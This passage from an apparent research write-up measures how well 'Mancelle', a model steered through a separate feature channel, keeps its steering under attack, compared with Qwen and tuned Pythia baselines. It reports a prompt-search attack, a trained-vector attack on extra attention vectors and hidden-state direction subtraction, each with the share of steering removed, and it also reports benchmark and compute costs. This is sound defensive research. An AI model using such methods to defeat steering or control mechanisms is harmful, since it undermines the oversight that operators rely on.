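| Tuned Pythia, concept in prompt | 1.66 | 1.41 | 85% | 21 of 47 | 0.56 |
| Tuned Pythia, list of features in prompt | 1.26 | 0.92 | 73% | 11 of 33 | 0.44 |

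The prompt search removed about three-quarters of Qwen's steering, but only 8% of Mancelle's when the features came from examples and 12% when they came from a description. But Qwen is a poor comparison for judging the separate channel, because its developers trained it differently and on far more text.

The tuned Pythia models are closer to Mancelle. Castillo and colleagues had generated about 361,000 conversations with steered replies for Mancelle's post-training. They fine-tuned Pythia on the same replies, with the concept or its features written into the prompt. The version with the concept in words kept 85% of its steering under the prompt search and still scored higher than Mancelle. Much of the resistance to that attack can therefore come from fine-tuning alone. But the separate channel had a clear advantage against the two stronger attacks.

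This comparison favours the tuned Pythia in one respect, because it received the concept in the same form in training and testing. Mancelle was trained with features extracted from the replies but tested with features from separate examples or a description.

The smaller model allowed a stricter comparison, because the team also trained an ordinary decoder of similar size on the same data with the same recipe. Mancelle-400M has 412 million parameters and the decoder has 399 million. After the attacks, Mancelle-400M steered by examples scored 1.25 to 1.50, and the ordinary decoder scored at most 0.83. The decoder kept a similar share of its steering, but its steering was much weaker before the attacks.

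Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the separate channel. The ordinary decoder saw the steered replies in post-training but wasn't trained to follow a concept given in its prompt, and such training had raised Pythia's score without attacks from 0.45 to 1.61. The ordinary decoder also had no feature labels in pretraining. Testing a decoder that read the same labels as ordinary tokens would separate the benefit of the labels from the benefit of keeping them out of the text.

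The steering also had to be strong. With Mancelle-3B's features at their basic strength, the concept score was 0.26, about the same as with no steering. It reached 1.31 only at six times that strength, the highest setting tested. The concepts were mostly topics, such as terms for electrical connections, so the results don't show that a feature for honest or careful advice would hold equally well.

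### Costs and weak points

Mancelle-3B scored slightly lower than the tuned Pythia on a combined set of benchmarks, at 0.317 compared with 0.338. Castillo and colleagues attribute this to repeating the training data nearly ten times. Repetition is a less convincing explanation for Mancelle-400M's score of 0.154, because the ordinary decoder trained on the same data scored 0.221. Part of that gap may come from using parameters for an encoder, which leaves Mancelle-400M with a smaller decoder than the model it was compared with. But a 286-million-parameter control model with a decoder of exactly the same size still scored 0.213.

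Mancelle-3B's replies when steered by examples were also less fluent than Qwen's with the concept in its prompt, scoring 0.97 out of 2 compared with 1.57. Qwen's much longer training probably explains a good deal of that difference.

Labelling the corpus took only 5–10% of the compute budget for Mancelle-3B because the team could reuse the labels each time they repeated the data. For a corpus of the same total length without repeats, they estimate that labelling would take about half as much compute as pretraining.

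The separation does little against someone who can alter the model's internal states. The team subtracted a concept's direction from one layer's hidden states, the reverse of steering with a vector. This removed up to 39% of the effect of steering Mancelle by examples, while its replies kept at least 80% of their fluency. For Qwen with the concept in its prompt, the figure was 11%.

Mancelle can also be attacked through the 14 extra vectors that each of its text tokens supplies directly to the attention layers. When the trained-vector attack could set these freely, Mancelle kept only 28% of its steering. Real tokens can't supply such extreme values, so a user who can only type could not do the same. Neither attack can change the encoder's vectors, but the decoder combines them with hidden states that an attacker can change by setting the extra vectors.
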